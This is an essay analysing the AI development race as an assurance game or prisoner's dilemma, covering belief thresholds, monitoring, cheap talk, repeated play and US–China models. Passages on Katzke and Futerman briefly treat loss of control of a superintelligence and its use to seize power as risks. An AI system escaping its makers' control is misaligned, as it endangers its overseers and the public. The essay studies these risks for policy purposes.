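# Trust and credible commitments in the race to advanced AI

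## What an assurance game is and how beliefs decide it

Companies and governments are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. This competition rewards speed, because a developer that tests a system thoroughly, delays a release or abandons a dangerous project spends time and money, and may fall behind if its rivals do not do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies could therefore build riskier systems than the public wants, and riskier than they themselves want. Each might gladly take more care if it could count on the others to do so too, but it has to decide before it knows whether they will.

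Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, models this situation as an assurance game, or stag hunt. The second name goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters lying in wait for a deer, any of whom may leave his post if a hare runs past. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) describes a version in which a hunter can catch a hare alone, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a share of a deer is worth more than a hare. Everyone does best if everyone hunts the deer, but a hunter who is unsure that the others will may be sensible to go after a hare.

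### Two developers and a threshold

Two AI developers can take the place of the hunters. Each chooses between restraint (holding back or taking agreed precautions) and racing (going ahead at full speed). The payoffs below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Developer races** | 3 (T) | 2 (P) |

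Each figure is the payoff to the developer in the row, and the rival faces the same payoffs. If both hold back, both have time to make their systems safe, and each gets 4. A developer that races while the other holds back gains a lead but has hardly tested its system, so it gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that holds back alone loses its position and still has to live with whatever the other builds, so it gets 0.

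If the rival is going to hold back, the developer gets 4 from holding back and 3 from racing, so it should hold back too. If the rival is going to race, the developer gets 0 from holding back and 2 from racing, so it should race. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both race. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer the equilibrium where they hold back, but neither can get there by itself.

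What should a developer do if it is unsure about the rival? Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, since it pays nothing when the rival races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice when 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* exceeds 2/3. In general the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is the better choice for oneself, is

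(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A developer loses P − S, here 2, by holding back when its rival races. It loses R − T, here 1, by racing when its rival would have held back. Because the first loss is twice the second, the developer will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least twice as likely to hold back as to race.

This is a demanding standard. A developer that is 60% confident that its rival will hold back still races, because it expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. It does so even though mutual restraint is the outcome it likes best. An observer who saw only the racing might well conclude, wrongly, that the developer was reckless or greedy.

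Racing in this game is what John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the risk-dominant choice. In a symmetric two-player game, that is the choice with the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to do either. At even odds, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. Mutual restraint has the higher payoff and racing the lower risk, and rational choice theory does not settle which should take priority. Skyrms's own numbers favor the safe choice slightly more. His hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does and his deer is worth 4 or nothing, so hunting deer is better only if the other hunter's chance of doing the same is above 3/4.

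Risk dominance also affects what happens over time. Skyrms reviewed models of populations whose members mostly copy whatever has worked best and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are rare, such a population spends almost all its time hunting hare, because it takes fewer mistakes to shift it from deer to hare than from hare to deer. These models describe large groups of imitators, unlike the handful of AI developers, who have lawyers and strategists. But Skyrms also observed that the theory of rational players offers little help in leaving the bad equilibrium once everyone is in it. Each player would have to change its mind about what the others will do, and the theory doesn't explain how that happens.

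### More rivals

David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand people can hardly do so. Agreement is already much harder with five. Suppose that each of five developers gets a payoff of 4 from restraint if all five hold back and 0 otherwise, and a payoff of 3 from racing if the other four hold back and 2 otherwise. Restraint is then the better choice only for a developer that is more than 2/3 confident that all four rivals will hold back. If the rivals choose independently and each holds back with probability *q*, the chance that all four do is *q*⁴, so *q* has to be above about 0.90. Even if each rival is 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 0.41.

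Two of these assumptions are somewhat pessimistic. The first is that rivals choose independently. If they all respond to the same news or follow the same leader, their choices will move together, and in the extreme case the whole group is as easy to rely on as a single rival. The second is that restraint achieves nothing if even one rival defects. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, analysed a more general game in which the reward for the risky choice (here, restraint) rises with the number of players who make it, so partial restraint is worth something. How much it would be worth in AI depends on whether one fast and careless developer can do most of the damage alone.

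### When cheating pays, and what detection does

If the reward for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5 and the rest of the table stays the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now gives a developer 5 rather than 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races, so racing is better however confident the developer is in its rival's restraint. The formula gives a threshold of 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Both developers still prefer mutual restraint, at 4 each, to mutual racing, at 2 each, but each would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

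So changing one number can turn a problem that assurance can solve into one that it cannot. People disagree about which kind of payoffs the real race has.

Monitoring can change these payoffs, however. Suppose each developer can watch the other and detects 80% of cheating in time to respond, which it does by racing too. In those cases the cheater gets 2, as in any ordinary race, and the victim gets 1.5 because it has lost some ground. In the other 20% of cases, the original payoffs apply.

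Take the assurance game first. Cheating is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, down from 3. Being cheated is worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2, up from 0. The threshold becomes

(2 − 1.2) / ((4 − 2.2) + (2 − 1.2)) = 0.8 / 2.6,

or about 0.31, where before it was 0.67. A developer that thinks its rival will more likely race than hold back, say with 60% probability, should now hold back anyway. For the group of five, the confidence it needs in each rival drops from 0.90 to about 0.74, if detection works equally well against all of them.

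In this example, detection lowers the threshold more by limiting what an honest party loses if it is wrong about its rival than by reducing what a cheater gains. The threshold would be 0.44 if detection only protected the victim and 0.53 if it only reduced the cheater's gain. Discussions of verification nevertheless tend to concentrate on deterring cheating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, deterrence is indispensable. Protecting the victim alone would still leave a cheater with the temptation payoff of 5, which is more than the 4 from mutual restraint. Under the same 80% detection, cheating is worth only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game with a threshold of 0.8 / 2.2, or about 0.36. With these payoffs, detection has to catch more than a third of all cheating to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

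If the cheater already has an irreversible lead when it is discovered, an 80% chance of discovery does not help the victim. The detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery, therefore matters as much as the detection rate. Even if every violation were discovered in time, the victim would end up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would have got by racing immediately, so the threshold would still be 20% confidence in its rival. The example also leaves out false alarms. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement on responsible development, in which case others have no clear violation to respond to.

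### Three reasons to doubt a rival

A developer can doubt its rival's restraint for quite different reasons, and the payoff table on its own does not separate them.

A trustworthy developer prefers mutual restraint to cheating a restrained rival, as in the table with payoffs of 4 and 3. An exploitative developer prefers to cheat, as in the version with 4 and 5. It can be hard to tell from outside which type a rival is. Trust here means the probability a developer assigns to its rival being trustworthy.

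A perfectly trustworthy rival may also race out of fear, because it will not hold back if it is less than 2/3 confident in the developer. Jervis (1978) showed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* how such fear reinforces itself. If a hunter says aloud that he suspects the others, he gives them reason to think that he will leave his post. They are then more likely to leave theirs, which makes his suspicion reasonable.

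Even if the rival's leaders trust the other side and want to hold back, they may be unable to. Jervis's hunter may fail to control himself when he sees a hare. Leaders can change their minds, and they cannot bind the leaders who replace them. A company's board can replace its chief executive, and a government may not know what one of its own agencies is building.

Moderate doubts of each kind can add up to make restraint not worthwhile. Suppose a developer is 85% sure that its rival is trustworthy, 85% sure that a trustworthy rival would feel safe enough to hold back, and 85% sure that such a rival could control its own side. The probability that the rival holds back is then 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61, which is below the threshold of 2/3. At 90% each, the probability is about 0.73, and restraint becomes worthwhile.

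The remedies differ too. Evidence that the rival has little to gain from cheating addresses the worry about its preferences. It does not help with a frightened rival, which needs evidence about the developer itself. Jervis notes that when Nikita Khrushchev signalled to John F. Kennedy that he was willing to take Soviet missiles out of Cuba, he also stressed that the Soviet Union understood it could not launch a successful attack on the United States. Khrushchev said this to remove any American reason to strike first. Such reassurances do not help when the rival's leaders lack control of their organisation. The developer can then resolve its doubt only if it has some way to see what the organisation actually does.

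### Common knowledge

Two developers can both be trustworthy, and each be certain that the other is, yet still end up racing. Suppose the first thinks there is a 40% chance that the second wrongly believes it would cheat. A rival with that belief would race, so the first developer puts the probability of the rival's restraint at 0.6 at most. That is too low to justify holding back, so the first developer races. It was mistaken about what the rival believed, though it had judged the rival's character and aims correctly.

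The two sides lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined the idea in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Common knowledge explains why a public announcement can achieve what two private assurances cannot. After a private assurance, each side still has to wonder whether the message arrived and whether the other side believed it. When both hear the same statement in the same room, they have much less to wonder about.

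Askell and colleagues think that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical to starting cooperation, and that a false impression that others do not share it can do damage, particularly between countries with different languages and cultures. This seems right, but common knowledge of what everyone wants does not determine whether they cooperate. Two developers may both know the whole payoff table, and know that they both know it, yet still race because each expects the other to.

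### Why a promise may say nothing

Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in some games a bare promise carries no information. The payoff table above describes such a game. A developer that intends to hold back wants its rival to hold back too, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. A developer that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. Either developer would promise restraint and ask for the same in return, so the promise gives the rival no reason to change its estimate of how likely the developer is to hold back.

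Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Aumann's objection applies only to stag hunts in which a player who doesn't cooperate gains from the other's cooperation. If a hare is worth 3 whatever anyone else does, a hunter who plans to catch one has no reason to lie about it. A developer that races presumably does gain when others hold back, so the objection would apply to it.

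Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but doubted the conclusion. They considered a developer that expects its rival to believe its promise. In the assurance game, that developer would want to keep the promise, since keeping it yields 4 and breaking it yields 3. If it expected the rival to ignore the promise, it would want to break it. Both outcomes are consistent, and logic alone does not determine which one occurs.

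In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested how messages affect cooperation among students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners, using payoffs like Aumann's with thresholds of 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. Without messages, players cooperated 35% of the time, and both players in a pair cooperated in 16% of cases. Charness then let one player in each pair mark their intended move on a slip of paper. Players announced cooperation in 95% of these messages, and both players then cooperated in 282 of 315 cases, or about 90%.

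That is a striking result against Aumann, but two variations limit it. When Charness changed the payoffs to those of a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the senders still announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of them cooperated. The receivers did not believe the messages and cooperated just as rarely. In the other variation, the game was still a stag hunt, but everyone knew that the sender had made a choice before writing the message. Cooperation followed a cooperative message only a little more than half the time, and results varied widely between groups. The message held true in 60 of 60 cases in one group and in 3 of 46 in another.

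Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Both players in their experiment sent messages at once, and they concluded that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers a particular choice by the other. According to Charness, who had an earlier version of their results, players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when there were no messages. Charness tried the same payoffs on his own students with one-way messages and got nearly the same high cooperation as before. He could not say for certain what explained the difference.

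The players were students playing for about ten dollars, while AI companies have billions at stake, so I would not read much into the exact percentages. The prisoner's dilemma variation is the most relevant to AI. In Charness's stag hunts, everybody could see from the payoffs that the other player would rather cooperate than cheat. An AI developer cannot see that about its rival. If the rival may be exploitative, its promise may be of the kind that nine out of ten senders broke. To learn more, the developer would need a costly signal from the rival, meaning an act that an exploitative developer would not find worthwhile.

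### What makes restraint easier between states

Jervis was writing about states, and he began from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size threatened every country with a coast. Two states that want only to keep what they have can therefore frighten each other into an arms race.

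He argues that restraint becomes more likely when mutual restraint is more rewarding, being exploited is less harmful, exploiting the other side is less rewarding, mutual racing is more harmful, and each side expects the other to hold back. Askell and colleagues later gave much the same list for AI companies. The first four conditions change the payoffs and so lower the threshold. In the example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, changing any one payoff by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, at which point racing is no longer risk-dominant.

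Jervis thought the strongest of these forces was how much a player would lose by being exploited. A hunter who will starve tonight if he eats nothing will go for the hare even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions and stop it then. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it insisted on a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. A state that can survive being cheated can, in effect, move second, so it doesn't need to race just because it suspects a rival. Some American analysts around 1960 argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because Soviet leaders would then be less nervous.

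This has limits. A state that nobody can hurt may use its safety to exploit others. Making mutual racing more harmful can also go too far. If mutual racing becomes the worst outcome of all, a prisoner's dilemma turns into a game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Jervis thinks the best case is a state that loses little if others cheat and a lot if cooperation collapses.

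The other half of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* is about technology. The dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If they can, a state may be able to protect itself without alarming anyone.

A state can trust a rival too little or too much. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not the possibility that neither would. Thirty years later the British made the opposite mistake and treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. Reassurance is the right policy if a rival is frightened, but it is disastrous if the rival is exploitative.

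### Playing more than once

According to Jervis, inspection helps by giving warning. Breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones helps in a similar way, because each side can check whether the other has kept its part before risking more. Either side would also gain little from a single betrayal compared with what continued cooperation would bring.

Skyrms gives an example that starts with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 probability of another, so the expected length of the game is two and a half rounds. Each player either always defects or follows a strategy called Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and always defecting after that.

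Two Trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in total. A player who always defects against Trigger gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 7. A Trigger player earns a total of 4 against a constant defector, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. Each player now does best by matching the other's strategy, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Its belief threshold is 1 / (0.5 + 1), which is 2/3 again.

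Repetition makes cooperation possible but not safe, and a player who expects others to defect will still defect. The general result is the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game, including cooperation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits its early versions to Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and to Ariel Rubinstein. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann counted trust, loyalty and revenge among the things that repeated games can explain by self-interest alone. But players can also sustain perpetual defection, and which outcome they reach still depends on what they expect of each other.

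The threshold depends heavily on the chance of another round. In Skyrms's example, a 0.9 chance lowers it to about 0.11, so even a small chance that the other player will cooperate justifies an attempt. If the chance of another round is below 0.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Askell and colleagues expect companies to interact many times, which should give them reason to cooperate early and build trust, but they add that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. A developer that expects its next system to give it an insurmountable lead does not have to fear what its rivals will do in the following round.

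## Two accounts of the race between the United States and China

The usual case for racing also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would gain a lead that nobody could close. If that country could dominate all the others, the argument goes, the United States cannot let China build superintelligence first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

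Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, titling their report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The two games differ in whether a state would rather win alone (T in the earlier payoff table) or have both sides hold back (R).

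### How the case for racing can defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of those who want to race and ask what else follows from them. One premise is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or intervene to stop it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because its owner could not dominate a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care most about their own survival. On this view, states race to avoid being dominated and do not want to dominate others for its own sake.

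If these premises hold, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or a cyberattack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and doubt all of them. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but a project that large is hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might think it could win the race itself and so see no need to attack. In that case the race would be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

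The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the military premise makes it both worse and more probable. A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. And an advance large enough to outpace every rival would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

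Even a system that obeyed its owners could destroy liberal democracy in the country that built it. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. If the project were fast and secret, the public would also have little chance to influence how that power was used.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. Their claim that an agreement could survive even if verification is far from perfect depends on how large these dangers are. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A state that cares only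 about survival counts Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

The example also implies that the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build superintelligence. Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description of the game. With the payoffs as described, the United States would hold back if it put the chance of Chinese restraint above 1/9, or about 11%.

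The gap between 11% and 90% matters much more than what the game is called. With the values in the American example, the threshold is one minus the probability that racing ends in disaster. If war, loss of control and political collapse together made that probability 50%, the United States would need to be 50% confident in China. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on the total danger being high, but they do not estimate it.

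Their argument also depends heavily on its premise about survival. If winning has no value beyond safety, it gives a state nothing that mutual restraint would not, and any risk from racing makes restraint preferable. But some people who want to race value winning for more than safety. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The danger to democracy would also matter little to a leader who expected to hold the new power, or who did not govern a democracy.

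### What RAND's model says

The RAND report's title is more definite than its contents. Abraham and colleagues describe two identical countries that choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The baseline corresponds to restraint and the accelerated pace to racing, though restraint here means going more slowly. They assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI.

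The country that develops advanced AI first receives A, and the other receives B, which includes what it can gain by adopting the winner's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, each country suffers an expected harm of c from possible disasters such as war, misuse or loss of control. The expected payoffs to the country in the row are as follows.

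| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country races** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), which we can call the edge. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the edge is larger than c, and an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if the edge is smaller. With their payoffs, the earlier formula for the belief threshold reduces to the edge divided by c.

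Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and a country that goes slowly alone has a one in four chance of being first. The edge is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If each country would lose 20 in a disaster, c is 20 times the probability that racing causes one. These invented numbers illustrate how a rising risk changes the game.

| Risk of disaster from racing | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Belief threshold |
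|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | none: prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 15% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 25% |

At a risk of 5%, each country races even if it is certain that the other will not. Just above 10%, a country would hold back only if it were almost sure that its rival would too. The risk has to pass 20% before a country would hold back at even odds that its rival will do the same. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

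Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, c or x, so their model cannot show which game the United States and China are in. But they think both countries will have reason to race until they share a view of the dangers and know that they share it.

The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer could add to the danger. In the example, if a second racer added more than 2 to the expected cost for each country, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

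### Racing over many rounds

AI development takes years, and governments can change their minds in that time. If the two countries played a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they would race in every one. Neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither would have anything to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start. With no known end, patient players can keep holding back, but Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would itself end the game.

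They therefore give each round a probability p that AGI does not arrive. In such a round, the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI investments: C each if both hold back, D each if both race, and F for a country that races alone. If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × (edge − c) < C − F.

In an assurance game the left side is negative, so restraint holds unless racing alone has a clearly higher payoff before AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint must have the higher payoff during that time. With the 5% risk from the table and an 80% chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, its payoff must be at least 0.25 higher per round than that of racing alone. Restraint might have this advantage if, for instance, customers preferred properly tested products.

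Countries can do better if they respond to each other. Suppose both hold back until one races, after which both race for good. Restraint then survives when

(p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p) × edge + p × (F − D).

If the ordinary returns are the same whatever the countries do, this reduces to whether c is greater than (1 − p) times the edge. At a 5% risk, c is 1 and the edge is 2, so restraint can be sustained if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. With the same numbers, the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, a cheater gets its head start for only one round, but the race it starts exposes it to disaster until AGI arrives.

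A round in this model is the time a cheater has before its rival responds, including the time the rival takes to detect the cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

### The prize, the loser's fate and the danger

A larger gap between winning and losing increases the edge and pushes the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, if losing meant subjugation and B fell from 2 to −10, the edge would rise to 5 and the risk of disaster would have to exceed 25% before the game changed. If the loser could adopt most of what the winner had built and B rose to 8, the edge would be only 0.5, and a risk above 2.5% would change the game.

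Some scholars doubt that the gap would be so large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, while others expect espionage to erase any lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage.

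Katzke and Futerman reply that a bigger prize also means a bigger danger. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, and list this assumption among the limits of their model. But if a decisive advantage doubled both the edge and the expected harm from disaster, the belief threshold would stay the same. A link between prize and danger changes the game only if the danger grows faster than the prize.

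The two analyses also use "restraint" differently, which may be the main reason they disagree. For Katzke and Futerman, it means that neither state builds superintelligence, so nobody loses, while in the RAND model both states go slowly and one of them still loses. Suppose that losing is as bad as extinction and counts as 0, while safety counts as 1. If both states stop, each gets 1. A state that races while the other stops gets 1 minus the risk of disaster, so stopping together is better if there is any risk at all. If both states merely slow down, each has an even chance of being first and gets 0.5. A state that races while the other goes slowly has a three in four chance of being first, so it gets 0.75 times its chance of avoiding disaster. Slowing down together is then better only if the risk is above one third. Two states that are terrified of losing may therefore find it easier to agree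 to stop than to slow down, provided that each can see that the other has stopped.

### The argument from the cost of doom

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model to argue that the race is an assurance game. It replies to two arguments that treaties cannot work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind might never catch up, so any agreement would be extremely unstable. Hunter Ash argued on social media that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, which leaves no time to retaliate. He thought deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

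The forum model sets the payoff at 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, and the chance of losing control is d. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − d)W − dD. If d is greater than W/(W + D), this value is negative and the game is an assurance game. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if D equals W. If D is 9 times W, the threshold is 10%, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1%.

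The harm of losing to the other country does not affect this calculation, because a country avoids losing whether it races alone or pauses along with its rival. Fear of losing can make a country race when it doubts that its rival will pause, but it cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*, which announced the forum argument in advance, suspected that people who speak of a prisoner's dilemma may only mean that the right choice depends on what others do. If so, the term is wrong, because the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma is the same whatever others do.

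The argument is correct as far as it goes, but an agreement can be possible in this sense and still be unachievable. In the forum model, the belief threshold is (1 − d)W/(dD). If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a country that sees a 10% risk of doom has to be completely certain that its rival will hold back, and at 15% it still needs to be 63% confident. It would hold back at even odds only if it put the risk above about 18%. The post cites Amodei and Elon Musk as putting the risk at 10% or more, which may be only just enough. They also run companies, not the governments that would have to sign a treaty.

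Aschenbrenner's objection rests on both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will act on it. If doom is likely and bad enough, the forum argument rebuts his point about the incentive, but the fear remains. That fear is what makes cooperation fail in an assurance game, and the post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. Ash's worry that a rival could build superintelligence in secret is also mostly about detection.

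A commenter on the post questioned the ratio. People who expect superintelligence to put vast resources at the service of their values, or leaders who hope it will save them from ageing and death, might think victory is at least as good as doom is bad. For them, the figure goes back up to 50% or more. The author replied that most government leaders are not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

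### Five factors that move a race

The five factors that Askell and colleagues list for companies closely match the conditions that Jervis gave for states. All five help cooperation in an assurance game, but only two of them can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

| Factor | What changes | Can it end a prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will hold back | No |
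| Shared upside | Mutual restraint (R) is worth more | Yes, if R rises above T |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone (S) hurts less | No |
| Low advantage | Racing alone (T) pays less | Yes, if T falls below R |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing (P) is worse | No |

Protecting the victim does not remove the temptation to race alone, as the earlier example of detection showed, and neither does making mutual racing worse. Askell and colleagues observe that any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but that the reverse is not true. If nobody knows which game the countries are playing, preparing for a prisoner's dilemma is therefore safer, though the necessary measures may be more expensive.

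Sharing the gains is one such measure. In the RAND example with a 5% risk, if the winner were certain to share enough of its AI to raise the loser's payoff from 2 to 7, mutual restraint would be worth 8.5 and racing alone 8.25. The game would then become an assurance game with a threshold of 75%, even though racing was no more dangerous than before. But a country with a decisive advantage would have little reason to keep a promise to share, and its rival would know that in advance.

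A higher risk of disaster makes racing alone less attractive and mutual racing worse, both of which encourage restraint, but it also makes holding back alone more painful. In the RAND model, the effects on mutual racing and on holding back alone cancel out, because a country suffers the same disaster whether or not it joins the race. The net effect is a smaller temptation to race alone.

Trust and incentives also affect each other. According to Askell and colleagues, the more a company visibly trusts another, the more trust it should earn in return. Showing trust does not work on a country in a prisoner's dilemma, which races whether or not its rival trusts it.

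### When the two states see different games

Suppose instead that the two countries disagree about the risk of disaster, with one putting it at 20% and the other at 5%, and that the other numbers are as before. The cautious country sees an assurance game, with payoffs of 6 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The rival sees a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 7, 5 and 3 in the same order, so it will race whatever the cautious country does. If the cautious country knows this, it races too, since it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country then ends up worse off, by its own estimate of the danger, than if both had held back.

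A single country that sees a prisoner's dilemma is therefore enough to produce a race. The cautious country cannot prevent it by proving its good intentions, because its rival would race even if convinced. It can try to persuade its rival that the risk is above 10%, the threshold for restraint to become possible. But a competitor could give such a warning whether or not it was true, so evidence that the rival's own scientists can reproduce would be more convincing. The alternative is to reduce the gain from racing alone, for example through early detection. This approach does not require the two countries to agree about the danger.

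If the cautious country does not know what its rival believes, it has to guess how likely its rival is to hold back. With these numbers, it should hold back too if it thinks the chance is better than even. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem among companies, where those that underestimate the risk are more tempted to race. Cautious companies therefore trust them less and expect more harm if they win.

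The model can imply that the United States is more likely to cheat than China, although American writers usually assume the reverse. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced systems, and China on spreading them through its economy. If China believes that a country can do almost as well by adopting AGI as by inventing it, its B might be 8 while the American B is 2. At a risk of 5%, China would then see an assurance game with a threshold of 50%, and the United States would see a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins", which implies a very large gap between A and B. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that American racing could provoke it to start.

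When one state is ahead, another outcome is possible that the symmetric models rule out. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, with a 15% risk of catastrophe when states race. The outcome depends on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be. Both states may pause whatever the other does, both may race, or they may face an assurance game. In the fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is far enough ahead to be cautious, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and does not fear a catastrophe enough to give up that chance.

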